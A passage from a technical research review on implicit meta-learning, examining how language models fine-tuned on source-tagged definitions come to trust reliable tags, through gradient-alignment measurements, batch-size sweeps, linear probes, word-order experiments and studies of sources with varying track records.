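Each gradient is a vector containing the slope for every parameter in the model, averaged over all the tokens in a document. With 320 people per tag and six questions about each, the average covers 1,920 pairs.

The answers in these pairs fit the definitions for both tags, so the answers about qwe are true of Curie and those about bgn are true of Darwin. New people are therefore a better test than people from Stage 1. In Stage 1, the false definitions conflict with the training answers, so alignment should be poor there even if the model ignores the tags. For new people, the tag is the only systematic difference between the two groups.

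### Results for the three metrics

The gradients of new definitions and their questions were better aligned for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one, as measured by both cosine similarity and inner product. The squared distance between the gradients either showed no effect or was possibly larger for the reliable tag. These results come from ten seeds.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to gradient norms, which were larger for reliable-tag definitions. The squared distance depends on norms as well as angles:

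$$\lVert g_D-g_Q\rVert^2=\lVert g_D\rVert^2+\lVert g_Q\rVert^2-2\,g_D\cdot g_Q .$$

Some made-up numbers show how one group can be better aligned and also further apart:

| | Norm of definition gradient | Norm of question gradient | Cosine | Inner product | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tag | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Unreliable tag | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

The inner product is the right metric of the three for predicting what a training step will do, and it favours the reliable tag. But the squared distance did not show the expected difference, even though it is the metric most directly tied to the proposed cause. The variance penalty that SGD is supposed to impose is a sum of squared distances between gradients.

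This doesn't refute the account, because the penalty acts on the training data and these people were not in it. For people who were in Stage 1, all three metrics favoured the reliable tag over five seeds. But for those people the false definitions conflict with the answers anyway, so the result is weak evidence for the penalty.

The norms of the question gradients also appeared larger for the reliable-tag group. The questions carry no tag, all the aliases are new to the model, and the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the norms should not differ between groups. The difference may be chance, in which case the cosine deserves more weight than the inner product because it does not depend on the norms.

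The measurement would be more informative if it also compared each definition with questions about other people. If reliable-tag definitions were better aligned with all questions, and not especially with those about their own alias, the result would have little to do with IML. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted to compare all pairs of documents but could hold only a few gradients in memory at once. A random sample of mismatched pairs would avoid that problem, since it needs only two gradients at a time.

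The other is to compute the question's gradient from the answer's tokens only. Currently, that gradient also covers the text of the question, including the alias. A step on bgn's definition could make the string "bgn" easier to predict wherever it occurs, which would count as alignment even if the model learned nothing about Darwin.

### Why alignment nearly restates the effect

By the first-order formula, a larger inner product for the reliable tag means that a small SGD step on definitions with that tag helps more with the corresponding questions. This is nearly the same effect as IML, but measured one step at a time and before Stage 2 begins.

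The overlap is easier to see when the steps are added up. Over $T$ small SGD steps on batches $B_t$, the loss on a question falls by approximately

$$\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\ell_Q(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t;B_t).$$

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) uses a sum of this kind, with validation loss in place of $\ell_Q$, to compare 23 training-data recipes over the first 2,000 steps of training. At low learning rates, the scores from a small GPT-2 model correlated strongly with those from a large one. The score estimates how well a recipe works but doesn't explain why it works.

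The measurement is still informative, because it could have found no difference. If IML depended on changes that build up only over the ten epochs of Stage 2, the gradients at the start would not have differed. An ordinary cosine could also have missed the effect, because Adafactor rescales each parameter's step. The result suggests that the difference is already there when Stage 2 begins. Computing the sum above during Stage 2, with Adafactor's actual steps in place of the raw batch gradients, would show how much of the final gap this first-order effect explains.

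Aligned gradients don't favour the gradient-alignment account over the latent-source account, since a learned representation of the source could also align them. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) makes the general point that examples with similar gradients influence training in similar ways and rely on similar parameters.

That paper studies models trained on facts about people, written in two languages. Models that transferred facts poorly between languages went through a phase in which their internal representations grouped examples by language instead of by meaning. These results suggest that a source tag might work similarly. If an unreliable tag made the model represent qwe's definition more as "a statement from that source" than as a fact about qwe, the gradients from the definition and from questions about qwe would be poorly aligned.

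The open question is what produced the alignment during Stage 1. Answering it requires changing the suspected cause, and the batch-size experiments were an attempt to do that.

### The batch-size sweeps

SGD's variance penalty weakens as batches grow, so if the penalty causes IML, larger batches should produce less IML. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B to convergence at a range of batch sizes, mixing all the data in a single stage. IML weakened as the batch size rose and effectively disappeared at the largest size, about 16,000 documents.

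The full training set has roughly 17,000 documents, so a batch of 16,000 contains almost all of them. According to the penalty's formula, the penalty at this batch size is over a thousand times weaker than at the usual 256, given the same learning rate. IML disappears with the larger batch, as the gradient-alignment account predicts.

Performance on every other group of people fell too. A model that has learned less from its training data has presumably learned less about which tag is reliable, and it may be worse at answering questions of any kind. Either would shrink the gap between the tags even if the implicit penalty played no part. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say this makes it hard to attribute the loss of IML to SGD's bias.

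Work on other tasks suggests that poor training alone could account for most of the pattern. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 30 million parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, and tuned four optimizers, including Adafactor and plain SGD, separately for each size. All four did worse as batches grew. The experiment used a fixed amount of text instead of training to convergence, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that large batches can hurt a language model even after careful tuning.

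In a second sweep, with Pythia-1B and five seeds, larger batches again tended to give less IML. But the trend may have reversed at the smallest batch size, 32 documents, where the penalty should be strongest. With so few seeds, this could easily be noise.

If the reversal is real, it still has explanations that fit the gradient-alignment account. One is that a penalty can be too strong. When Smith and colleagues added their penalty to the loss of an image classifier, test accuracy rose and then fell as the penalty got stronger. At a fixed learning rate, the variance penalty is about eight times stronger at a batch size of 32 than at 256.

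The optimizer's settings are another possible cause. An earlier study had found that language models did worst at very small and very large batch sizes. Marek and colleagues repeated its experiments and found that the poor results for small batches came from incomplete tuning. Adam averages squared gradients over a number of steps, which cover very little text when batches are small. Averaging over more steps made small batches competitive. Adafactor keeps a similar average, so a batch-size sweep that keeps Adafactor's settings fixed changes more than the strength of the implicit penalty.

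No replication of the gradient measurements or the batch-size sweeps seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Out-of-Context Abduction* offers a different interpretation of IML but does not measure gradients. The direct evidence therefore comes from one 2024 paper and models with at most a few billion parameters.

### Separating the penalty from poor training

An experiment with image classifiers shows how to remove the confound. Geiping and colleagues wanted to know why full-batch training does so much worse than SGD on CIFAR-10, and they changed one part of the training at a time:

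| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many epochs and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the gradient's norm | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with the explicit penalty and double the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |

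Full-batch training started about 20 percentage points behind SGD. Longer training and gradient clipping closed about nine-tenths of that gap before the penalty was added. Someone who compared only the top two rows could have attributed the whole gap to SGD's implicit bias, and the published IML sweeps include only that kind of comparison.

With the cap in place, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, but its error on new images was still about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD. The penalty did matter for this remaining gap. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty made accuracy slightly worse. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD, which already has it implicitly, made no significant difference.

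The same sequence would work for IML. Experimenters could first give the full-batch run as many updates as the small-batch run, then adjust it until both have the same training loss on the answers, and only then add the penalty. Training both to convergence is not enough, because a run can stop improving at a worse solution.

Results on CIFAR-10 alone would be weak evidence about whether this can work. *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (Novack, Kaur and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar penalty on four image datasets, tuning the learning rate and penalty strength for each. It used batches of 128 and 5,120 images, and calculated the penalty on groups of 128 images within each large batch.

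| Dataset | Small batch | Large batch | Large batch with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33% | 90.00% | 91.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01% | 66.45% | 70.22% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.64% | 27.71% | 37.78% |
| SVHN | 93.69% | 90.37% | 92.77% |

The penalty recovered between 72% and 85% of the lost accuracy. When Novack and colleagues calculated it on groups of 2,560 images instead, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 64.23%, lower than with no penalty. This suggests a control for IML. A penalty on small groups of documents should restore the effect, while the same penalty on groups of several thousand should restore much less of it. If both restored it equally well, variance between small batches would probably not be the cause of the effect.

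Some methods that control the length of each step without penalizing gradients nearly matched small-batch SGD on CIFAR-10, but none of those tested did on CIFAR-100. Because the result differed between datasets, an IML experiment should use the questions about creative works as well as those about famous people.

Novack and colleagues also found that their penalty eventually pushed gradient norms far below those of small-batch SGD. If a penalty restored IML, experimenters would still have to check whether the cosine between the gradients of definitions and those of their questions had also recovered.

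### Cost and choice of optimizer

The computation required may be the main reason nobody has run the full-batch control on a large model. Stage 1 takes about 1,260 updates at a batch size of 256, or 20 passes through the data. The same number of full-batch updates would take 1,260 passes, or 63 times as much computation. One seed of the two-stage experiment with Pythia-2.8B took Krasheninnikov and colleagues about six GPU-hours, so a full-batch seed might take around 380.

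Geiping and colleagues reduced the cost of the penalty by estimating its gradient from the ordinary gradient at two nearby points:

$$\nabla\tfrac12\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert^2\approx\frac{\nabla\ell\big(\theta+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(\theta)\big)-\nabla\ell(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This needs only one extra gradient calculation per group of documents, which roughly doubles the compute. Running twenty seeds with the penalty would then take about 15,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 20,000 for the whole original project.

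The theory behind the penalty also assumes plain SGD, which has a reputation for training language models badly. But Marek and colleagues found that SGD without momentum was competitive with Adam at very small batch sizes, and *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) found that well-tuned SGD with momentum could perform similarly to Adam at small batch sizes. SGD falls further behind Adam as batches grow, though, so switching to it would make the confound worse at the full-batch end of a sweep.

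A control that needs less compute would keep the batch size fixed and weaken the penalty by splitting each step into several smaller ones, as Smith and colleagues did. Replacing each step with four smaller ones makes the penalty a quarter as strong and takes four times as much compute as ordinary training, or roughly 24 GPU-hours per seed. The gradient-alignment account predicts less IML in this run, and fewer updates could not explain the drop, because the model would receive four times as many. General accuracy might still fall, as it did for the image classifiers, so the runs would need to be matched for accuracy on questions about people without definitions.

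## What the model stores about the source, and where the label must stand

If selective retrieval is correct, the model uses the definition of xyz and ignores the definition of abc because of their tags. Its internal activity should then differ between the two aliases when it answers a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for this difference with linear probes.

A linear probe is a simple classifier. It takes the vector $h$ of a network's activity at one layer and one token, computes a weighted sum $w\cdot h+b$, and uses the sign of the result to choose between two labels. Researchers fit the weights on some examples and test them on others. A probe that does well shows that the activity carries the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. For example, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separated true statements from false ones with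 94% accuracy, using activity from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

### Probing for the tag

After a model had finished Stage 1, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave it test questions about Stage 1 aliases. They trained one set of probes on its activations to predict whether an alias had a definition, and another to predict which tag the definition carried. All the questions were of the same type and all the aliases were three tokens long, so the probes could not rely on question type or alias length. No alias appeared in both the probes' training data and their test data. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

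Both sets of probes failed with definitions in the standard order, "[tag] xyz Cleopatra", but succeeded when the researchers trained a model on definitions with the alias first, "xyz [tag] Cleopatra". IML occurs with either order.

The failed probes count against the simplest form of selective retrieval, in which the model recalls an alias's tag and then uses or ignores the definition accordingly. If the model worked that way, the tag should be detectable in its activations while it answers. In Stage 1 the tag also perfectly predicts whether the definition fits the QA pairs, so the failed probes are also evidence against the model representing, as it answers, whether the definition is true. The successful probes don't offset this evidence, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

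The two orders probably give different results because the standard order never requires the model to predict the tag from the alias. In "xyz [tag] Cleopatra", the tag comes straight after the alias, so the model has to learn which tag follows xyz to lower its loss.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues found something similar when they tried to teach a 1.1-billion-parameter model to cite its training documents (*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, 2024). They attached an identifier to each of 100,000 documents about invented people, then asked the model for the identifier of the document behind an answer. A single identifier at the beginning or end of a document gave poor results. When they put the identifier after every sentence, the model's top choice was the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers. They suggest that the model links a single identifier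 to the whole document, but links a repeated one to each fact.

### How much a failed probe rules out

A failed linear probe is only partial evidence that the model doesn't encode the tag, because the model could encode it in a way that no weighted sum can extract. The probes may also have had little data. Each Stage 1 person has one held-out question, which belongs to one of six types. If the probes used only those questions, restricting them to one type left about 170 aliases per tag before filtering by length. But the probes for the alias-first order presumably had no more data, and they worked.

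A weak tendency would also be hard to detect. Suppose the model recalls the stored name for 60% of aliases with the reliable tag and 50% of those with the unreliable tag, and a probe detects every successful recall without error. The best guess of the tag from this signal alone would be right only 55% of the time. An explicit record of the tag would allow nearly perfect guesses. The probe results are therefore much stronger evidence against such a record than against a small difference in retrieval rates. The gap between the tags on ordinary questions was small.

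The probes also covered Stage 1 people, whose QA pairs had already given the model most of the information it needed. For bgn and qwe, the definition is the only source of information, so retrieving it would help the model more. Probes trained on Stage 2 aliases would test the hypothesis more directly.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a refined version of selective retrieval that doesn't require the model to store the tag. The model learns to retrieve only from the place where it stores reliable-tag definitions. It retrieves "Cleopatra" for xyz, and random noise for abc or for an alias with no definition.

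They find this plausible but say it is not entirely clear why the activity would not reveal that the model had retrieved noise. One possible answer is that the noise resembles a name. If looking up abc produces something like a random famous person, the activity for abc looks like the activity for another alias with a good definition. The same name would be right for one alias and wrong for the other, and no single direction in the activity would separate right retrievals from wrong ones.

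In the refined hypothesis, the tag has its effect during training rather than when the model answers. It affects where the model stores a definition, and the lookup is the same for every alias. Like the original hypothesis, this version predicts aligned gradients.

### Traces of when the model learned something

Later work shows that probes can find traces of a fact's origin in a model trained on very similar data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of QA pairs, one after another. Each set covered different people, 16,000 in all, again under random aliases, and no label marked which set a person belonged to. They then asked the model about each alias and probed its activations for signs of when it had learned about that person.

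Probes distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probes had not been trained on. The average activity for each of the six sets also fell along a line in the order of training, at least in a suitable two-dimensional projection. When the researchers mixed all the sets from the start, the probes' accuracy dropped to 50%, so the probes had not been picking up some accident of the aliases. The effect mostly remained when the researchers matched the early and late examples on the size of the activity or the confidence of the model's predictions.

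The position along the line mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a set. Training again on an old set moved that set to the recent end. After 30 further epochs on all six sets mixed together, probes could still distinguish the first set from the last about 63% of the time, although nothing in the mixed training rewarded keeping them apart. This makes it more believable that an arrangement from Stage 1 could last through the ten epochs of Stage 2.

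In another test, the researchers took a model that had trained on two sets and fine-tuned it to report which set an alias came from. It was right about 80% of the time on aliases left out of the fine-tuning. The model can therefore use the trace in its own computation, though there is no evidence that it does so in ordinary use. The trace is also rather coarse. When every person appeared in both sets, with different questions in each, probes identified which set had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased that signal completely.

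These results make the failed tag probes a little more informative, because they show that a linear probe can recover a fact's origin from questions about random aliases. They don't explain IML, since the model trains on bgn's and qwe's definitions in the same stage, so the definitions don't differ in recency. But it would be worth repeating the reporting test with tags, by fine-tuning an IML model to name the tag for half of its aliases and testing it on the rest. Fine-tuning can exploit information that a linear probe misses, so a failure here would be much stronger evidence that the model has no usable record of the tag.

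### Six word orders

A definition has three parts, which allow six orders. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the two-stage experiment with all of them, using 20 seeds:

| Definition | Tag before name? | Alias before name? | IML on entity attribution | IML on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [tag] bgn Darwin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| bgn [tag] Darwin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| bgn Darwin [tag] | No | Yes | No | Weak |
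| Darwin bgn [tag] | No | No | No | Apparent, but odd |
| [tag] Darwin bgn | Yes | No | No | No |
| Darwin [tag] bgn | No | No | No | No |

In the last three rows, the alias follows the name, and the model did very poorly on entity attribution with either tag. This fits the *reversal curse*, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts put the name first and others put the description first, and each appeared in 30 wordings.

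When a test prompt kept the training order, the largest model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. When the prompt reversed the order, accuracy was about zero, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt, so the problem isn't a general inability to reverse statements.

Berglund and colleagues tentatively blame a "myopic" gradient update. Training on "A is B" changes how the model predicts B from A, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the model will later have to predict A from B. Results with other training objectives support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which was trained partly to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama.

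For IML, a definition such as "[tag] Darwin bgn" teaches the model to produce the alias from the name, but the questions start from the alias. If the model can't use the definition whatever its tag, the tag can't affect its answers. The bottom rows of the table are therefore weak evidence about how the model treats sources.

"Darwin bgn [tag]" is a partial exception. After Stage 2, the model did better on ordinary questions about aliases with the reliable tag, although it had shown no significant difference between the tags in Stage 1. But during Stage 2, accuracy fell for aliases with the unreliable tag and for aliases that never appeared in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect a different mechanism, and a general decline in performance seems to be part of it.

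The informative order is "bgn Darwin [tag]", where the alias comes before the name, so the reversal curse doesn't prevent the model from using the definition. In Stage 1, the model did better on people with reliable-tag definitions on every test, but it could have done so without using the tag, because the false definitions conflict with the training answers. In Stage 2, where only the tag separates the two groups, the advantage disappeared on entity attribution. It remained on ordinary questions, statistically clear but weaker than in the orders that put the name last.

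### Why a late label has so little effect

An ideal reasoner would not care whether it learned the source's name before the statement or after it. A left-to-right language model does care, because it predicts each token from the tokens before it. Treat the alias, the name and the tag as one token each. The loss on a definition with the tag at the end is then

$$-\tfrac13\left[\log p(\text{bgn})+\log p(\text{Darwin}\mid\text{bgn})+\log p(\text{tag}\mid\text{bgn, Darwin})\right].$$

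The middle term trains the model to predict Darwin from bgn, and it doesn't include the tag. Given the same parameters, its gradient is therefore the same whichever tag comes next. If the tag comes first, the corresponding term is $\log p(\text{Darwin}\mid\text{tag, bgn})$, so the tag can change what the model learns about bgn from that prediction, as in the earlier one-layer example.

A late tag can still affect learning indirectly, through the last term. In Stage 1, the reliable tag follows names that fit the QA pairs about the alias, so a model could learn to predict the tag by checking whether the name fits. If it did, training it in Stage 2 to predict the reliable tag after "bgn Darwin" might push it towards representing bgn as someone the name Darwin fits.

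The tag could also influence predictions through repetition. After the first of Stage 2's ten passes, the model may already associate the alias bgn with the tag that followed it, and this association could affect its next prediction of "Darwin". Either route could produce the weak effect on ordinary questions. Running Stage 2 for a single pass would leave only the first route, though one pass may teach the model too little to measure.

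Pretraining experiments suggest that a label at the end of a document can change what a model learns because the model has to predict it. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web pages with labels such as the page's address or a score for its educational quality. They included the labels in the loss only when the labels came at the end. A model matched ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion with the best labels at the start, and after 80 billion with the best labels at the end.

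Early labels did not always work better. A coarse quality score helped slightly when placed at the end and not at all when placed at the start. These experiments also measured general ability, not whether the models believed some pages more than others. In a study closer to IML, *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that a model's representations did not group source names by reliability when the names came at the end of each text.

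If prediction order is the cause, changing it should change which definitions produce IML. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversal tasks. With this method, a model trained on "Darwin bgn [tag]" would also see "[tag] bgn Darwin", so definitions originally written in the first order should begin to show the full effect. The reverse of "bgn Darwin [tag]" is "[tag] Darwin bgn", which puts the tag early but the alias last, so reverse training should help much less there. An explanation based only on whether a document names its source would not predict this difference.

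### What remains of the two accounts

The word-order results are hard to reconcile with a model that estimates a document's reliability only after processing all of it, because such a model would treat "bgn Darwin [tag]" much like "[tag] bgn Darwin". The latent-source account is therefore consistent with the results only if the model infers the source as it processes the text, with the tag changing how it processes the words that follow. The refined form of selective retrieval is also consistent with them, since a tag at the start can affect where the model stores a name.

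It is less plausible that the model looks up the tag when answering. With "bgn Darwin [tag]", the model is trained to predict the tag from text that includes the alias, so it should recall the tag at least as well as in the standard order, yet IML is much weaker. Nobody seems to have published probes for this order, though they would be a useful check. If they found the tag, the model would have a record of the source available and still show no effect on entity attribution.

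The gradient-alignment account is also consistent with this result, because a late tag can't change the gradient of the term that links the alias to the name. Any difference in alignment between the tags would have to come from predicting the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported gradient measurements only for definitions in general, without comparing word orders. Repeating the measurements for "bgn Darwin [tag]" should show a much smaller gap in alignment than for the standard order. A gap of the usual size would be a serious problem for the account, because the gradients would be aligned without producing the usual IML.

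## How trust follows a source's track record

In the experiments so far, one tag was always right and the other always wrong. Most real sources, from good newspapers to message boards, are right about some things and wrong about others. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 varied the track record by degree, and in all of them models followed a source more closely when its record was better.

### Two invented news sources

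Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned the base version of GPT-3-175B on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the sources. These descriptions show which source was right, as the QA pairs do in the IML experiments.

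For the other 20 chatbots, the model had only the two conflicting reports. The researchers asked it what each of these chatbots did and counted how often the answer agreed with TechNews. They repeated the fine-tuning five times at each level of reliability. The last column of the table gives the belief of the ideal reasoner described earlier, which starts from a Beta(1,1) prior.

| TechNews's record | Answers that agreed with TechNews | Standard deviation over five runs | Ideal reasoner's belief in TechNews |
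|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 right | 98% | 2 points | 98% |
| 36 of 40 right | 100% | 0 points | 88% |
| 30 of 40 right | 92% | 6 points | 74% |
| 20 of 40 right | 60% | 7 points | 50% |

The bottom row should be 50%, since the two sources had equally good records. Five runs of 20 questions give only 100 answers, so the extra ten points could be chance. GPT-3 may also have already treated a source called TechNews as a better authority on chatbots than one called BusinessNews. Swapping the names would show whether it did.

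The test required the model only to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tried a version in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source said the chatbot would, but the early results were inconclusive. The results in the table are therefore closer to entity attribution than to full internalization.

Selective retrieval could also produce these numbers. The model may have stored both reports equally well but learned that unattributed descriptions usually agree with TechNews, so it gives TechNews's version when a question names no source. A simple check is to put "BusinessNews" in front of the question. If the model then gave BusinessNews's version as readily as it gives TechNews's, the preference would come from recall, not from how much the model learned.

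### Matching the odds or picking the better source

Someone who is 74% sure that TechNews is right can give its version 74% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching, or give it every time, which they call maximizing. GPT-3's score of 92% is between the two, closer to maximizing.

The training loss rewards matching, at least in the model's probabilities. Suppose unattributed descriptions agree with TechNews 75% of the time, and the model gives TechNews's version a probability of $q$. Its expected loss on that choice is

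$$-0.75\log q-0.25\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.75$, where it equals 0.56. A model that put 99% on TechNews would have a loss of 1.16. But if the experimenters record only the single most probable answer, a model with perfectly matched probabilities scores 100%, because TechNews's version is always the more likely one.

The model could agree with TechNews 92% of the time without trusting it more than the evidence justified. Suppose the model's log-odds in favour of TechNews averaged 1.04, which corresponds to the ideal reasoner's 74%, but varied from chatbot to chatbot because it learned some descriptions better than others. If this variation were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.74, the model's most probable answer would agree with TechNews 92% of the time.

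The same noise would give 99.7% for a source that was right 36 times out of 40, and practically 100% for a perfect one. The observed scores were 100% and 98%. This is only a consistency check, because the noise level comes from the 92% score and the other two scores are close to 100%. Measuring how much the model trusted TechNews would require recording the probabilities it gave to both versions.

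### When the tag and the definition disagree

Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the track records of both tags together, so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the reliable-tag definitions fit the QA pairs and the same fraction of the unreliable-tag definitions don't. The main experiment uses $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the tags carry no information about whether a definition is true.

The experiment measured the result by entity attribution. At $\alpha=0.5$, the model did not distinguish between the tags, and how well it learned a definition depended only on whether the definition fit the answers about its own alias. As $\alpha$ rose, the gap between the tags grew. Accuracy also rose for true definitions with the reliable tag, so how well the model learned one true definition depended partly on how accurate the others with the same tag were.

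Most surprisingly, at $\alpha=0.95$ the model was more likely to give the name from a *false* definition with the reliable tag than the name from a *true* definition with the unreliable tag. This happened even though it had trained on five answers about each alias, which contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

A reasoner who knew everything about the people would never do this, because it would reject any name that the answers contradict. But a model with 2.8 billion parameters doesn't know everyone's nationality and century of death. At $\alpha=0.95$, the odds that a definition is true are 19 to 1 with the reliable tag and 1 to 19 with the unreliable one, so switching the tag changes the odds by a factor of 361. The answers outweigh the tag only if they change the odds by more than that.

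Suppose, as before, that a randomly chosen name fits all five answers one time in 50. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a true definition *seems* not to fit, because the model is wrong about the person. Compared with a definition that seems not to fit, one that seems to fit has its odds multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)/0.02}{\varepsilon/0.98}=\frac{49(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This falls below 361 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 12%. An error rate of roughly 2.5% on each of the five facts is enough to reach that, and Pythia-2.8B very probably has a higher one. Following the tag over the answers can therefore be sensible for a reader with patchy knowledge. If this is the explanation, larger models should follow the answers at values of $\alpha$ where Pythia-2.8B follows the tag.

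There is also a less flattering explanation. The definition is the only training document in which the alias and a name appear together. In the main experiment, when an alias was falsely defined, the model never named the person whom the answers actually fit. No other name therefore competed with the false one, and the answers could at most make the model less likely to give it.

### Conflicting biographies in different styles

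A random tag has no meaning to a model before fine-tuning, but real documents contain cues that the model has seen many times. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining usually mixes documents without recording their sources, so a model has to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. Li and colleagues tested whether such features affect what a model learns when documents disagree.

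The researchers invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. To compare two styles, they made two conflicting versions of each person's details and presented each version in five texts, using a different style for each version. They wrote 50 templates per style with help from GPT-4. A text in the style of a novel might begin "Once upon a time", while a newspaper text gives the facts sooner.

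They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these texts for five epochs, then compared the probabilities it gave to pairs of short, plain statements, such as two sentences naming different employers for the same person. The preference score is the share of pairs in which the model gave the first style's version a higher probability.

| Comparison | Score for the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
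| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The formal styles beat the informal ones by similar margins and tied with each other. When each model trained on a single style, with no conflicting information, those trained on newspaper or scientific texts learned faster and ended up more accurate. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. Pythia-6.9B scored 77.3% on that comparison, and two Chinese models tested on Chinese text scored 57.2% and 60.1%.

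A pair counts the same in these scores whether the model favours the newspaper's version by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1, so the scores aren't probabilities of belief. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) warns that, in pairwise comparisons, a model that only reproduces training frequencies will favour the truth if the errors take several forms. That problem doesn't arise here, because each person had exactly two versions and the model saw both equally often.

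More seriously, the scores may not reflect trust at all. Formal texts may just state facts in a way that is easier to learn. The newspaper's lead over the novel was 80.1% for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers, which is odd if the model generally distrusts novels.

Li and colleagues also ran the test with statements written like a novel. The average score hardly changed (64.8%), so the model was not just favouring whichever style resembled the test. But the score fell to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for university majors. The wording of particular facts evidently matters a great deal, and these comparisons alone are weak evidence that the model trusts one kind of source more than another.

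### Building a preference and reversing it

Li and colleagues explain these preferences with the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. They propose that a model identifies features that indicate how well a text agrees with the rest of the data, and uses them to select which texts to learn from. For example, newspapers agree with other documents more than novels do, because novels describe events that never happened.

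To test this, they created preferences from scratch. Texts now began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two sets, A or B. They also split the people into two groups. For people in the evidence group, the training data contained two conflicting texts, one from each set, plus some neutral texts that named no newspaper. Of the neutral texts, $m$ supported A's version and $n$ supported B's. For people in the test group, the data contained only the two conflicting texts, so nothing in their own biographies favoured either version.

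When the support was even, at 5 to 5, the model's score for A on the test group was close to 50%. The score rose as A's share of the support increased, up to the largest ratio of 9 to 1. This is essentially IML in a single stage of training, because the loss did not favour A's version of the test group's biographies.

At 9 to 1, the score kept improving until about the tenth epoch, although an ideal reasoner would have had all the evidence after the first. This suggests that the score was limited by how fast gradient descent could build the preference, not by how much evidence the data contained about the sources.

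In another version, every text named the same source, *Global News*, with a volume number. The numbers were below 1,000 for A and above 1,000 for B, and the model again came to prefer the better-supported set. The researchers describe this as learning by comparing numbers, but counting digits would work equally well, since numbers below 1,000 have at most three. No single string marked the better-supported set, so the model must have based its preference on some property that many strings share.

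A ratio of 9 to 1 is not quite the same as TechNews being right 90% of the time. TechNews was wrong about some chatbots, whereas most of the neutral texts agreed with set A about *every* person in the evidence group. A reader who believed the majority would conclude that A was always right, however small the majority.

The score's gradual rise fits better with a model that predicts what a neutral text would say. At 9 to 1, a neutral text would give A's version nine times out of ten. But even that model would favour A in every pair if its predictions were perfect, however small A's majority. As with GPT-3, the intermediate scores probably come from preferences that vary from person to person.

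The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from reversing a preference the model already had. Without an evidence group, Llama 2 strongly preferred newspapers to novels. When the researchers added an evidence group that supported the two styles equally, the preference disappeared. When the neutral texts favoured the novels 9 to 1, the model preferred the novels. The test group's biographies had the same styles in all three cases, so clearer prose in the newspapers can't explain the change.

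The ideal reasoner would also behave this way. If it started from Beta(16,9), which gives newspapers a 64% chance of being right, and then saw them win 250 of 500 disputes with novels, its estimate would fall to 266/525, or about 51%. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can override the preference, but not that consistency created it during pretraining. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test that, and that results on synthetic biographies may not carry over to real data.

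They also trained a model on the same biographies with the newspaper's name at the end. For two names from each set, they averaged each model's internal activity over all the tokens of a biography and plotted the averages along the main directions in which they varied. The averages for names from the same set lay close together when the names came at the beginning, but the two sets were not distinguishable when the names came at the end.

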